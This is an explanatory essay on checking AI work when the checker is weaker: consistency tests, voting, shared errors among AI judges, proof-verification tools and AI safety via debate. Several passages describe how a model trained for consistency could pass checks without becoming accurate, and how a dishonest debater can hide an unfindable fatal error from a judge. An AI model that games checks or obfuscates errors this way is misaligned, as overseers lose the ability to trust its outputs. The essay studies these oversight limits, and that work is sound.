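These tests are most useful when a model is better at its task than the people checking it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried them on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Hardly anyone could judge whether a rating of 0.4 is right, but a beginner can see that some positions must have the same rating. Only pawn moves and castling depend on which way the board faces, so if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board shouldn't change who is winning, and neither should playing the only legal move.

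The program was consistent most of the time. In 200,000 random positions without pawns, its ratings of rotated or reflected boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Eight times as much search per position reduced failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to look for positions where the ratings disagreed, and found up to nine times as many failures as with random sampling. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a determined opponent could find.

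They also asked two OpenAI models for the probabilities of future events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5's total was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6 per cent of pairs, and GPT-4's in 10.9 per cent. A harder test used Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B)$ to equal $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. GPT-3.5 seriously failed this test in 68.6 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 still did in 58.8 per cent. Both models are long obsolete, but the comparison suggests that harder tests can expose faults even after a model has nearly mastered the easier ones.

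For a legal test, the team gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 real suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. People can see that something went wrong in these cases without knowing who deserved bail. However, a model that refused bail to everyone would pass this test.

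### A certain profit, and Bergen without rain

The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a set of forecasts is a natural measure of how inconsistent they are. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow and a 0.5 chance of no rain, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A bettor sells it one ticket for 0.7 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.5 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.2 and pays out 1 either way, for a guaranteed profit of 0.2. This is called arbitrage. If the two prices added up to less than 1, the bettor would profit by buying both tickets instead.

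Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this idea to ten kinds of check. They score a set of forecasts by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

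If $q = 1 - p$, the bracket equals 1 and the score is 0. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.043, less than the simple profit of 0.2 because the prices move. The score is also higher for a mismatch near certainty. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, though the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1.

Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed on 58 per cent of the pairs they made from questions on forecasting websites.

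The researchers used events that happened after the models' training data ended but before the tests, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. One check requires the chance of $A$, multiplied by the chance of $B$ given $A$, to equal the chance of both. Forecasters that did well on this check also tended to be accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on a set made from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that did better on this check were, if anything, less accurate. The study compared only a small number of forecasters, and part of the correlation exists because better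 models are both more consistent and more accurate. Consistency can still help people choose between forecasters before the outcomes are known, if they use the right checks.

A consistency test can't show that any one forecaster is accurate. A forecaster could apply the climate of the Sahara to Bergen, on the wet west coast of Norway, and give every day a 0.02 chance of rain, regardless of the days before. Its chance of a dry day would be 0.98, its chance of rain on both of two given days would be 0.0004, and its chance of rain on at least one of them would be 0.0396. These figures, and any others it gives, are consistent because they all come from one probability distribution. No combination of bets can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, so it passes all ten checks.

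It rains in Bergen on about two days in three, so the Sahara forecaster's average Brier score on whether it will rain tomorrow is about 0.64. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 would score 0.25, and the inconsistent model that said 0.7 would score about 0.22. A bettor who knew Bergen's weather could make a large profit by buying rain tickets for 0.02, but these tests are meant to work without such knowledge.

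### Asking the same question many times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. In *majority voting*, a developer collects many answers to one question and keeps the most common one. AI researchers often call this self-consistency, though it has little to do with logical consistency.

Voting works well when a model's mistakes lead to many different answers. Suppose a model gets a long calculation right 40 per cent of the time and gives each of ten wrong totals 6 per cent of the time. In 40 attempts, the right total should appear about 16 times and each wrong one two or three times. The vote will almost always pick the right total, even though most attempts are wrong.

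Voting can make matters worse when a wrong answer is tempting. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If a model answers 10 cents in 45 per cent of its attempts and 5 cents in 40 per cent, the wrong answer wins the vote about 70 per cent of the time with 100 attempts and about 95 per cent of the time with 1,000. Someone who saw only the results would find the larger vote more convincing.

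Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six models judge AI-written solutions to Olympiad problems that human experts had already graded. In the flawed proofs they examined that a model had accepted, the model had often copied the faulty step into its own reasoning and approved it there. In other cases it had invented the missing part of the argument without mentioning the gap. Running the model again helps only if it sometimes avoids these mistakes.

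The study also shows that a model's verdicts can be consistent without being correct. Naik and colleagues measured consistency by asking for each verdict three times and counting how often all three agreed. They measured correctness by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The smaller models came within about 10 percentage points of the leading ones in balanced accuracy but were up to 25 points less consistent. A model that rejected every proof would be perfectly consistent, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent. One strict set of grading instructions made the models reject more proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points.

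Voting can still be worth the extra computation. Liu reports a test in which a deliberately weak model judged mathematical solutions and could reject at most 5 per cent of the correct ones. On one set of problems, a single judgement rejected 54 per cent of the invalid solutions, and a vote of 16 judgements rejected 69 per cent. On two other sets, a single judgement could stay within the limit only by accepting every solution, while the vote rejected 38 and 36 per cent of the invalid ones. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, OSVerify, who include Liu. The improvement is large, but even in the best case 31 per cent of the invalid solutions were accepted.

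### Different models, same mistakes

Polling several different models does not fully solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

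Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

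Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, $\kappa$, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa$ tends to rise as models become more capable.

Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this trend. If a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. Questions with wrong keys also make up a growing share of apparent errors as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its test got wrong, sometimes with the same wrong option. Someone should check the key for those 160 before attributing the errors to the models. But a faulty key can't easily explain a shared error on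 a question where other models choose the official answer for good reasons.

Shared errors also distort the grades that models give each other. Suppose a judge that would get 80 of 100 questions right marks answers correct when they match its own, and it grades a weaker model that gets 60 right. If the judge's 20 mistakes all fall among the weaker model's 40, and the two give the same wrong answer 12 times, the judge will mark 72 answers correct. A stronger model gets 90 right. If its ten mistakes all fall among the judge's 20, and the two give the same wrong answer six times, the judge will mark 86 correct. The two models' grades then differ by 14 points, although their real scores differ by 30. Kim and colleagues found that judges in practice overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

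An outside judge doesn't necessarily help. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a large Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 per cent and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at 67 per cent. But on a version of the test with an answer key, Llama did better, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. The preference extended to models from other companies whose answers resembled the judge's, and it remained after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy.

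Several groups have since estimated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the usual formula is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

A panel of $n$ judges is equivalent to $n$ independent votes if $\rho$ is 0, but only one if $\rho$ is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and that varying the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training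 did not eliminate the shared errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The paper concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or better sources rather than consensus, but this goes too far. Weak models had as many votes as strong ones, which could account for some of the gap, and people need an answer key to find out which model is best.

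The paper also infers too much from the fact that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions when it concludes that the models collectively know the answers. If each question had four options and 15 people guessed at random, at least one of them would be right on about 98.7 per cent of questions ($1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 0.987$).

Some panels of AI judges work even though their members share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for online shopping, and estimated that together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every judge in it. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions. Like the half-copying witness, a judge that shares many of its errors with the others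 still adds something, but less than a full vote.

### Twelve clean reviews of one manuscript

The Manin constant conjecture is the claim that a certain number attached to some elliptic curves (a kind of cubic curve) is always 1 or −1. It had been open for more than 55 years. In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) present a proof that AI systems found under their direction, and an appendix records how the authors checked it. They discovered that the systems' first claim of success was false, because the argument proved only a weaker statement.

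After the systems produced what seemed to be a full proof, Zhuoni Chi ran twelve separate checks on it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. All twelve reported no mistakes. Shurui Liu then used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to run OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another judges them. OSVerify found a false claim that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the $p$-adic numbers, which include the rational numbers and many others. The error affected three places in the proof, and OSVerify suggested a fix. A later run with GPT-6 Astra found nothing further.

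This account comes from people close to the tool. Liu helped develop OSVerify, ran the check himself, and co-wrote both the proof and the notes that present the case as an example of what OSVerify can do. The two documents also differ slightly, because the notes add a third reviewing system, Claude Fable 5.1. There is still little doubt about the error, since a specialist can confirm that the claim is false without trusting whoever found it. The comparison between the tools is harder to trust. Developers are more likely to publicise their tool's successes, and nobody reports what a thirteenth ordinary check would have found or how many false alarms OSVerify raises on papers of this kind.

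The twelve passes are evidence about ordinary checking, whatever OSVerify's merits. If each check had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 72 times. For all twelve to miss it half the time, each would need a less than 6 per cent chance of catching it. So either the checks were very bad at spotting this error, or they tended to miss it together. We can't tell which from one case, but either way the twelve clean reports were much weaker evidence than twelve independent reviews would be.

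### Rewarding a model for consistency

If developers can measure consistency without knowing the right answers, they can also train for it, and a model may learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate. Answering 0.5 to every question satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. The checks it fails include the one on the chance of $A$ and $B$ together, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ isn't 0.5, and a longer version with three events. The arbitrage scores on those two checks also tracked accuracy best, so a developer who trained only on the easier checks would be using the less informative ones. Training on all ten would rule out this trick, but the Sahara forecaster would still pass every check.

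Paleka and colleagues measured both the consistency and the accuracy of a model's forecasts. Their program asks a model several related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent set that a bettor would trade towards. For example, forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite become about 0.60 and 0.40. With GPT-4o mini, this made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the program corrected for, and repeating the correction made them more consistent still. The forecasts did not become reliably more accurate, or more consistent on other checks. Averaging two answers could have cancelled some random error, but any such gain was too small to show up reliably.

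Fluri and colleagues had also found that improvement on one check did not carry over to another when they changed GPT-4's instructions. Telling the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together cut its serious failures on opposites from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Neither team trained a model to be consistent, and training would search for ways to pass the checks much more thoroughly than a change of instructions does.

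Accuracy and consistency rose together in Naik and colleagues' work on proof-checking. They used an AI agent to search for better grading instructions, and ended with a method that collects twelve judgements of each proof and accepts the proof if at least eight are favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of a small model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, and the share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times from 76.8 to 92.0 per cent. The search rewarded only accuracy, and the extra consistency was a by-product. To measure accuracy, the search needed proofs whose correctness people had already judged, and it used 200 of them.

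## Breaking an argument up so that weaker checkers can judge it

A model that judges a whole proof twelve times must search all of it for a fault each time. Judging a fault that someone has already pointed out can be much easier. One competition problem concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. According to an AI-written solution, every cut must run all the way across, so the pieces are parallel strips. The reason given is that if a vertical cut stopped partway, the rectangle beyond its end would also have a corner there, so three rectangles would share it.

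Expert graders accepted this solution. But suppose the cuts divide a square into a top half and two bottom quarters. The vertical cut between the quarters stops at the centre of the square. Only the two quarters have a corner there, because the point is in the middle of the top half's lower side. Anyone who sketches this can see within seconds that the claim is false. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) give this example in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They re-examined 200 graded solutions and changed five verdicts from valid to invalid.

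They also measured how much it helps a weak judge to be shown a specific proposed error. They tested gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, on 94 solutions to First Proof problems. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time and had to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones.

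The two scores aren't quite comparable. Human labels determined which solutions were bad, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, determined which proposed errors were serious. If the two models share blind spots, 0.90 is too high. The score also measures only how well the judge assesses errors that something else has already found, since a judge can't confirm an error that nobody proposes.

### How OSVerify reaches a verdict

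OSVerify, the tool that found the false claim in the Manin constant proof, separates finding errors from judging them.

1. A model cuts the solution into two consecutive parts and cuts each of those in two, unless a part is too simple to divide. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping passages.
2. For each passage, a *proposer* lists possible errors. It can see the problem and the whole solution, but concentrates on that passage.
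3. A *validator* takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. It does this 16 times for each.
4. The solution's score is the largest share of "serious" verdicts that any proposed error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Some faults in a proof are omissions, which can't be found in any single passage. For example, a proof that $n^2 + n$ is always even might deal only with even $n$. Every line would be true, but the case of odd $n$ would be missing. The proposer therefore checks for such omissions only when it examines the whole solution.

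The validator has to be strict about which errors it confirms, because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof. In one cost estimate, the proposer raised about 3.4 possible errors per solution. If it raised that many against a correct proof, and the validator wrongly confirmed each with probability 0.015, independently, the validator would reject about 5 per cent of correct proofs. A proposer that raised more possible errors would find more real ones, but would also give the validator more chances to confirm a false one.

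Without a good validator, experts can spend most of their time on false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested AI models in 2025 on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model found 21.1 per cent of them, and only 6.1 per cent of its reports matched a known error. That is about 15 unmatched reports for every match, although some of the unmatched reports may have identified real errors that nobody had recorded.

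A later checker, built on GPT-5, was much more precise on a different task. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used it to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. They could do this without searching the papers for mistakes themselves. The figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

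### What the filter saves

Nie and colleagues imagine a queue of AI-written proofs that experts can't read in full. An automatic filter rejects some, and experts read the rest. Let $p$ be the share of submitted proofs that are valid. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of bad proofs that the filter rejects, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid proofs that it rejects by mistake. For each valid proof that gets through, experts read

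$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

proofs on average. The 1 is the valid proof itself, and the fraction is the number of bad ones that get through with it.

Suppose experts have 1,000 proofs to check, of which 50 are valid, and a filter that screens the proofs first wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the valid ones. On average, 47.5 valid proofs get through. On the First Proof solutions, a vote of 16 whole-proof judgements rejected 36 per cent of the bad proofs, while OSVerify rejected 58 per cent. At those rates, voting would let through 608 of the 950 bad proofs and OSVerify 399. Experts would therefore read 13.8 proofs for each valid one with voting, and 9.4 with OSVerify.

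A better filter helps most when valid proofs are rare. If half the submissions were valid, the same improvement would cut the number of readings only from about 1.7 to 1.4. The formula also counts readings rather than hours, and the invalid proofs that get past a good filter may take an expert the longest to refute.

A pass from OSVerify is still weak evidence that a proof is correct. In the example with 50 valid proofs in 1,000, a pass raises the chance that a proof is valid from 5 per cent to about 11 per cent, so an expert who treated a pass as a clean review would usually be wrong.

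More votes would not have closed the gap between the two methods. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of whole-proof judgements from 16 to 64, the vote still rejected about 36 per cent of the bad First Proof solutions. OSVerify also did better when both methods used the same amount of computation. This fits the explanation that the weak model had trouble finding the error, since a model that searches poorly will mostly miss the same errors each time.

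The 58 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the same solutions they tested. Only 35 of those solutions were valid, so the 5 per cent limit on false rejections allowed just one. In a fairer test on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, they set the threshold using 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 bad solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. But the valid solutions in that test were official ones written by people, while AI models wrote the bad ones, so differences in style could have helped the judge.

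### Errors in eleven preprints

For research papers, Nie and colleagues replaced the weak model with leading ones. They ran OSVerify on eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed to solve central problems in different areas of mathematics. According to Liu, the topics included the quantum geometric Langlands programme and the trilinear Hilbert transform, and OSVerify used GPT-6 Astra.

OSVerify reported at least one nontrivial mistake in every paper, and OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, and the main conclusions survived after revision. Nie and colleagues don't name the experts. Their confirmation would be more reassuring if we knew whether they had any connection to the tool and how many reported errors they dismissed.

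The result fits the pattern that most unnoticed errors are repairable, but eleven papers are too few to rule out a substantial rate of fatal errors. If one paper in ten had a fatal error, a sample of eleven would contain none about 31 per cent of the time.

Liu gives another case in which a repair failed. Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two constructions in representation theory give the same result. Codex, an AI system, reviewed the draft, and then OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro produced a corrected version, which ChatGPT and Codex passed in three more reviews before OSVerify found a second fatal error.

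### Judging one step at a time

OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made step-level checking popular. It trained two kinds of AI checker on solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. One learned from whether each final answer was right. The other learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, and scored a solution by multiplying together the estimated probability that each step was correct. A solution with 20 steps, each rated 99 per cent likely to be correct, would score about 0.82.

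The researchers then had each checker choose the best of many solutions to the same problem. The checker trained on steps chose a solution with the right answer for about 78 per cent of the problems, compared with about 72 per cent for the checker trained on final answers. But this test measured only whether the final answer was right, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. In a proof, the conclusion is usually known in advance, so the steps are what need checking.

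Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, asks a model to rewrite each step of a proof in more detail instead of asking it whether the step looks right. The rewritten step must keep the original line of reasoning and reach the same claim. The model lists which facts come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources, and which are trivial background. It must prove each outside fact or give an exact source, and confirm that the fact applies. The process resembles a sceptical mathematician asking an author for more detail.

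Every step starts as "open". The model may mark a step "verified" only if the detailed version is complete, and "flawed" only if it can identify a specific fault, such as a false statement. It then rechecks each supposed flaw in case the objection is pedantic. The proof passes if every step is verified. If the model makes no progress in five consecutive attempts, it rejects the proof without reporting a mistake.

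Sun tested this on 21 solutions to First Proof problems. The method rejected all ten bad solutions and accepted eight of the eleven good ones. It gave the same verdicts in each of three runs, 18 of them correct. A standard instruction to judge the whole proof averaged 16 correct verdicts. But a plain sentence-by-sentence check, without the three lists, also got 18 right, accepting one more good proof and one more bad one than Sun's method. So the test doesn't show that the record-keeping is worth the extra work.

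The sample is also too small to show that the method never accepts bad proofs. A checker that accepted one bad proof in five would still reject ten in a row about 11 per cent of the time. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when asked simply to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that its training data included First Proof material, which would make its score a poor guide to its performance on new proofs.

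The three false rejections concerned conventions that specialists don't write down. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which people in the field take to be positive. Because the stated condition allowed those entries to be zero, the checker rejected a proof that was valid under the convention. An author could fix this with one sentence, so a human editor should treat such a rejection as a query.

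Step-by-step instructions can also make checkers too harsh. In the study by Naik and colleagues, the strict instructions that led models to reject correct proofs asked for a step-by-step evaluation. The researchers suggest that models may have objected to a local gap that the proof's overall structure resolves. One of their better instructions told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was nontrivial. This made use of a weakness, since models often fill gaps without mentioning them.

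### Rewriting a proof as separate modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* divides a proof at more natural places. A model rewrites it as *modules*, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. A record of the dependencies between modules rules out circular arguments. Another call to the model then checks one module at a time, assuming the modules that module relies on are correct. The result resembles a formal proof, except that an AI model does the checking and can make mistakes.

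In one solution to an Olympiad problem, an early result shows that a set $S$ can't contain both a number $d$ and its opposite $-d$. A later lemma uses this result as if it showed that all the non-zero members of $S$ have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set $\{1, -2\}$ contains no pair of opposites but has members of both signs. The mistake is easy to miss when the two passages are far apart. The rewritten proof puts the early result next to the argument that misuses it.

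When a model rewrites an argument, it might strengthen a premise or fix a faulty step, and the checker would then approve something the author never wrote. An optional stage compares the two versions and corrects differences, but it relies on the same kind of model. The same problem can arise when an AI system translates a proof into Lean, although Lean checks the translated version far more reliably.

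The three methods had these results on research mathematics:

| Method | What it checked | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSVerify with a weak model | 94 First Proof solutions, 59 of them bad | 42 per cent of bad solutions | At most 5 per cent of valid solutions |
| Step-level verification | 21 First Proof solutions, 10 of them bad | No bad solutions | 3 of 11 valid solutions |
| Pseudo-formalisation | 16 First Proof solutions with 24 errors | About a third of the errors | 23 per cent of reported errors |
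| Pseudo-formalisation | 100 papers with 109 known errors | Roughly 40 per cent of the errors after eight runs | Not known |

We can't rank the methods from these rows, because the models, proofs and measures differ from row to row. Missing an error is also not the same as accepting a bad proof, since a checker that finds one of three errors may still reject the proof for the right reason.

On the 16 First Proof solutions, pseudo-formalisation found 66 per cent of the errors in one run. The same model found 54 per cent when asked to judge each proof as a whole, with almost the same rate of false alarms. There were only 24 errors, so the difference is about three. The test on 100 papers is a more useful warning because it used errors that working mathematicians made and at first failed to notice. They had posted the papers online and later corrected a specific lemma, theorem or proposition.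 The model in that test was small, and stronger ones should find more, but its miss rate was near 40 per cent. That is far above the 10 per cent at which a report of no errors in a 1,000-step proof would be fairly reassuring.

### Debate over one disputed step

These methods all rely on a checker that searches for faults in good faith. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving this job to an opponent with an incentive to find them. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't have worked out the answer picks the winner, which training then rewards.

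Suppose one system claims a total for 1,024 payments, and a second system says the total is wrong. The judge has time to look at only one receipt.

1. The first system states a subtotal for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total.
2. The second system chooses the half whose subtotal it disputes.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After ten rounds, one payment remains, and the judge looks at the receipt.

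If the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong. A competent opponent can choose a wrong subtotal at each step, until the first system has to misstate a single payment. If the total is right, an honest first system can give correct subtotals throughout, and the opponent has nothing false to choose. The judge does ten additions and reads one receipt, instead of doing 1,023 additions.

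"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) showed that, with perfect play, debate could in theory let a fast judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs reach. It also reported a small experiment in which an AI judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right about 89 per cent of the time when two debaters, one honest and one not, chose the pixels, and 59 per cent of the time when the pixels were random. The experiment was only a demonstration of the idea, since pixels can't mislead in the way that sentences can.

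The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This is true for the payments because the second system can calculate every subtotal, but it isn't obviously true for arguments in general.

### Errors that nobody can find

In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A debater can give a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater knows how to find. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the faulty step.

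For example, let $N$ be the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and suppose a dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{N}$ into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of $N$. If all 1,000 claims were true, $N$ would be prime. But one is false, because the smaller prime is in one of the ranges, and the other 999 are true.

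The opponent can run a fast test that shows $N$ isn't prime without revealing its factors. One of the claims must therefore be false, but finding out which one would be a large step towards factoring $N$, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Cross-examining the dishonest debater doesn't help, because it can't identify the false claim either. If the judge picks a range at random, the chance of picking the false claim is 1 in 1,000. Even then, the range is far too big to search, so the debaters have to divide it again and the opponent has to guess again.

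The judge has no good rule for such cases. If an argument wins whenever the opponent can't name a faulty step, false conclusions can win. But if the opponent can defeat an argument just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any correct proof. In this example, the judge could check the opponent's claim by running the same fast test. The difficulty is serious when the judge can't check the opponent's reasons for doubt.

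OSVerify has the same limit, because its proposer has to name an error before the validator can confirm it. Human referees have this limit too. If the conclusion of a 166-page proof conflicts with other evidence, a mathematician may be confident that the proof is wrong, but will struggle to persuade anyone without finding the page that contains the error.

### Two replies and their assumptions

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras solved part of the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In the original theory, an honest debater might need vastly more computing power than any real system has. The new protocols let the honest debater win with a manageable amount of computing power, even if a dishonest opponent has far more. In outline, one system writes out a complete step-by-step argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges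 that step.

This deals with the claim that $N$ is prime, because the dishonest debater can no longer use "there is no factor in this range" as a step. The debater would have to write out the search, which would take far more than $10^{290}$ divisions. If an argument is short enough to write out, the honest opponent can check every step and find the false one.

The guarantee assumes that the question has an argument of manageable length, made of steps that a person could judge. Many mathematical proofs would qualify once someone had filled in their gaps. The assumption is much less likely to hold when a system has learned from many examples that something is true but can't lay out its reasons in steps.

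The same three researchers relaxed this requirement in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A *prover* divides its claim into parts. The other system, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each part is true and doesn't have to say which part is false. The prover must then choose a part and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

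In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.999. A prover that hasn't located the factor has no reliable way to show that any of these estimates is wrong. The estimator can therefore defend its doubts without finding the error, which was impossible under the old rules.

The new guarantee needs a different assumption, *stability*, which roughly means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the parts. The argument that $N$ is prime fails this condition badly, because changing each estimate from 0.999 to 1 turns a false conclusion into a certain one. An honest prover has to find an argument that is less sensitive to such changes.

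Long proofs may have trouble meeting the condition. If a proof has 10,000 essential steps and the estimator gives each an independent 0.9999 probability of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.37. At 0.99999 per step, it is 0.90. The conclusion then depends on differences in the fourth and fifth decimal places, which no human judge could assess. An argument with several independent routes to its main lemmas would be more stable, but most proofs give only one.

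### What happens with real judges

The theorems describe ideal players and a judge who gets the small final question right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate in a more ordinary setting. They collected 507 judgements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, from people with no expertise in those topics. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

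Among people who read debates, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison where a single AI adviser argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change. The debate readers finished about nine points above the comparison group, after starting about ten points below it.

That low starting point makes the improvement look larger than it is. With two options, random guesses are right half the time, so a group that started at 41.3 per cent would gain almost nine points by abandoning its first answers and guessing. After the debates, the group's accuracy was less than eight points above chance. The largest gain in accuracy, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, came when several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted. That is useful, but about a third of the verdicts were still wrong.

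Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar judges discussed a debate in a group, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority. The reverse happened in more varied groups.

Earlier trials also had mixed results. As Carro and colleagues summarise them, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, which gave the judge new information. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of oversight game in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four, success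 became less likely as the supervised system grew stronger.

None of these results shows how well a person could judge a debate about a long proof. Claims about supersonic aircraft don't reduce to a single step that anyone can check, so Carro and colleagues' judges had to weigh competing assertions. A mathematical debate could go better if it ends with a small algebraic claim, or worse if the disputed step takes a year of study to understand.

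### Training models to write checkable solutions

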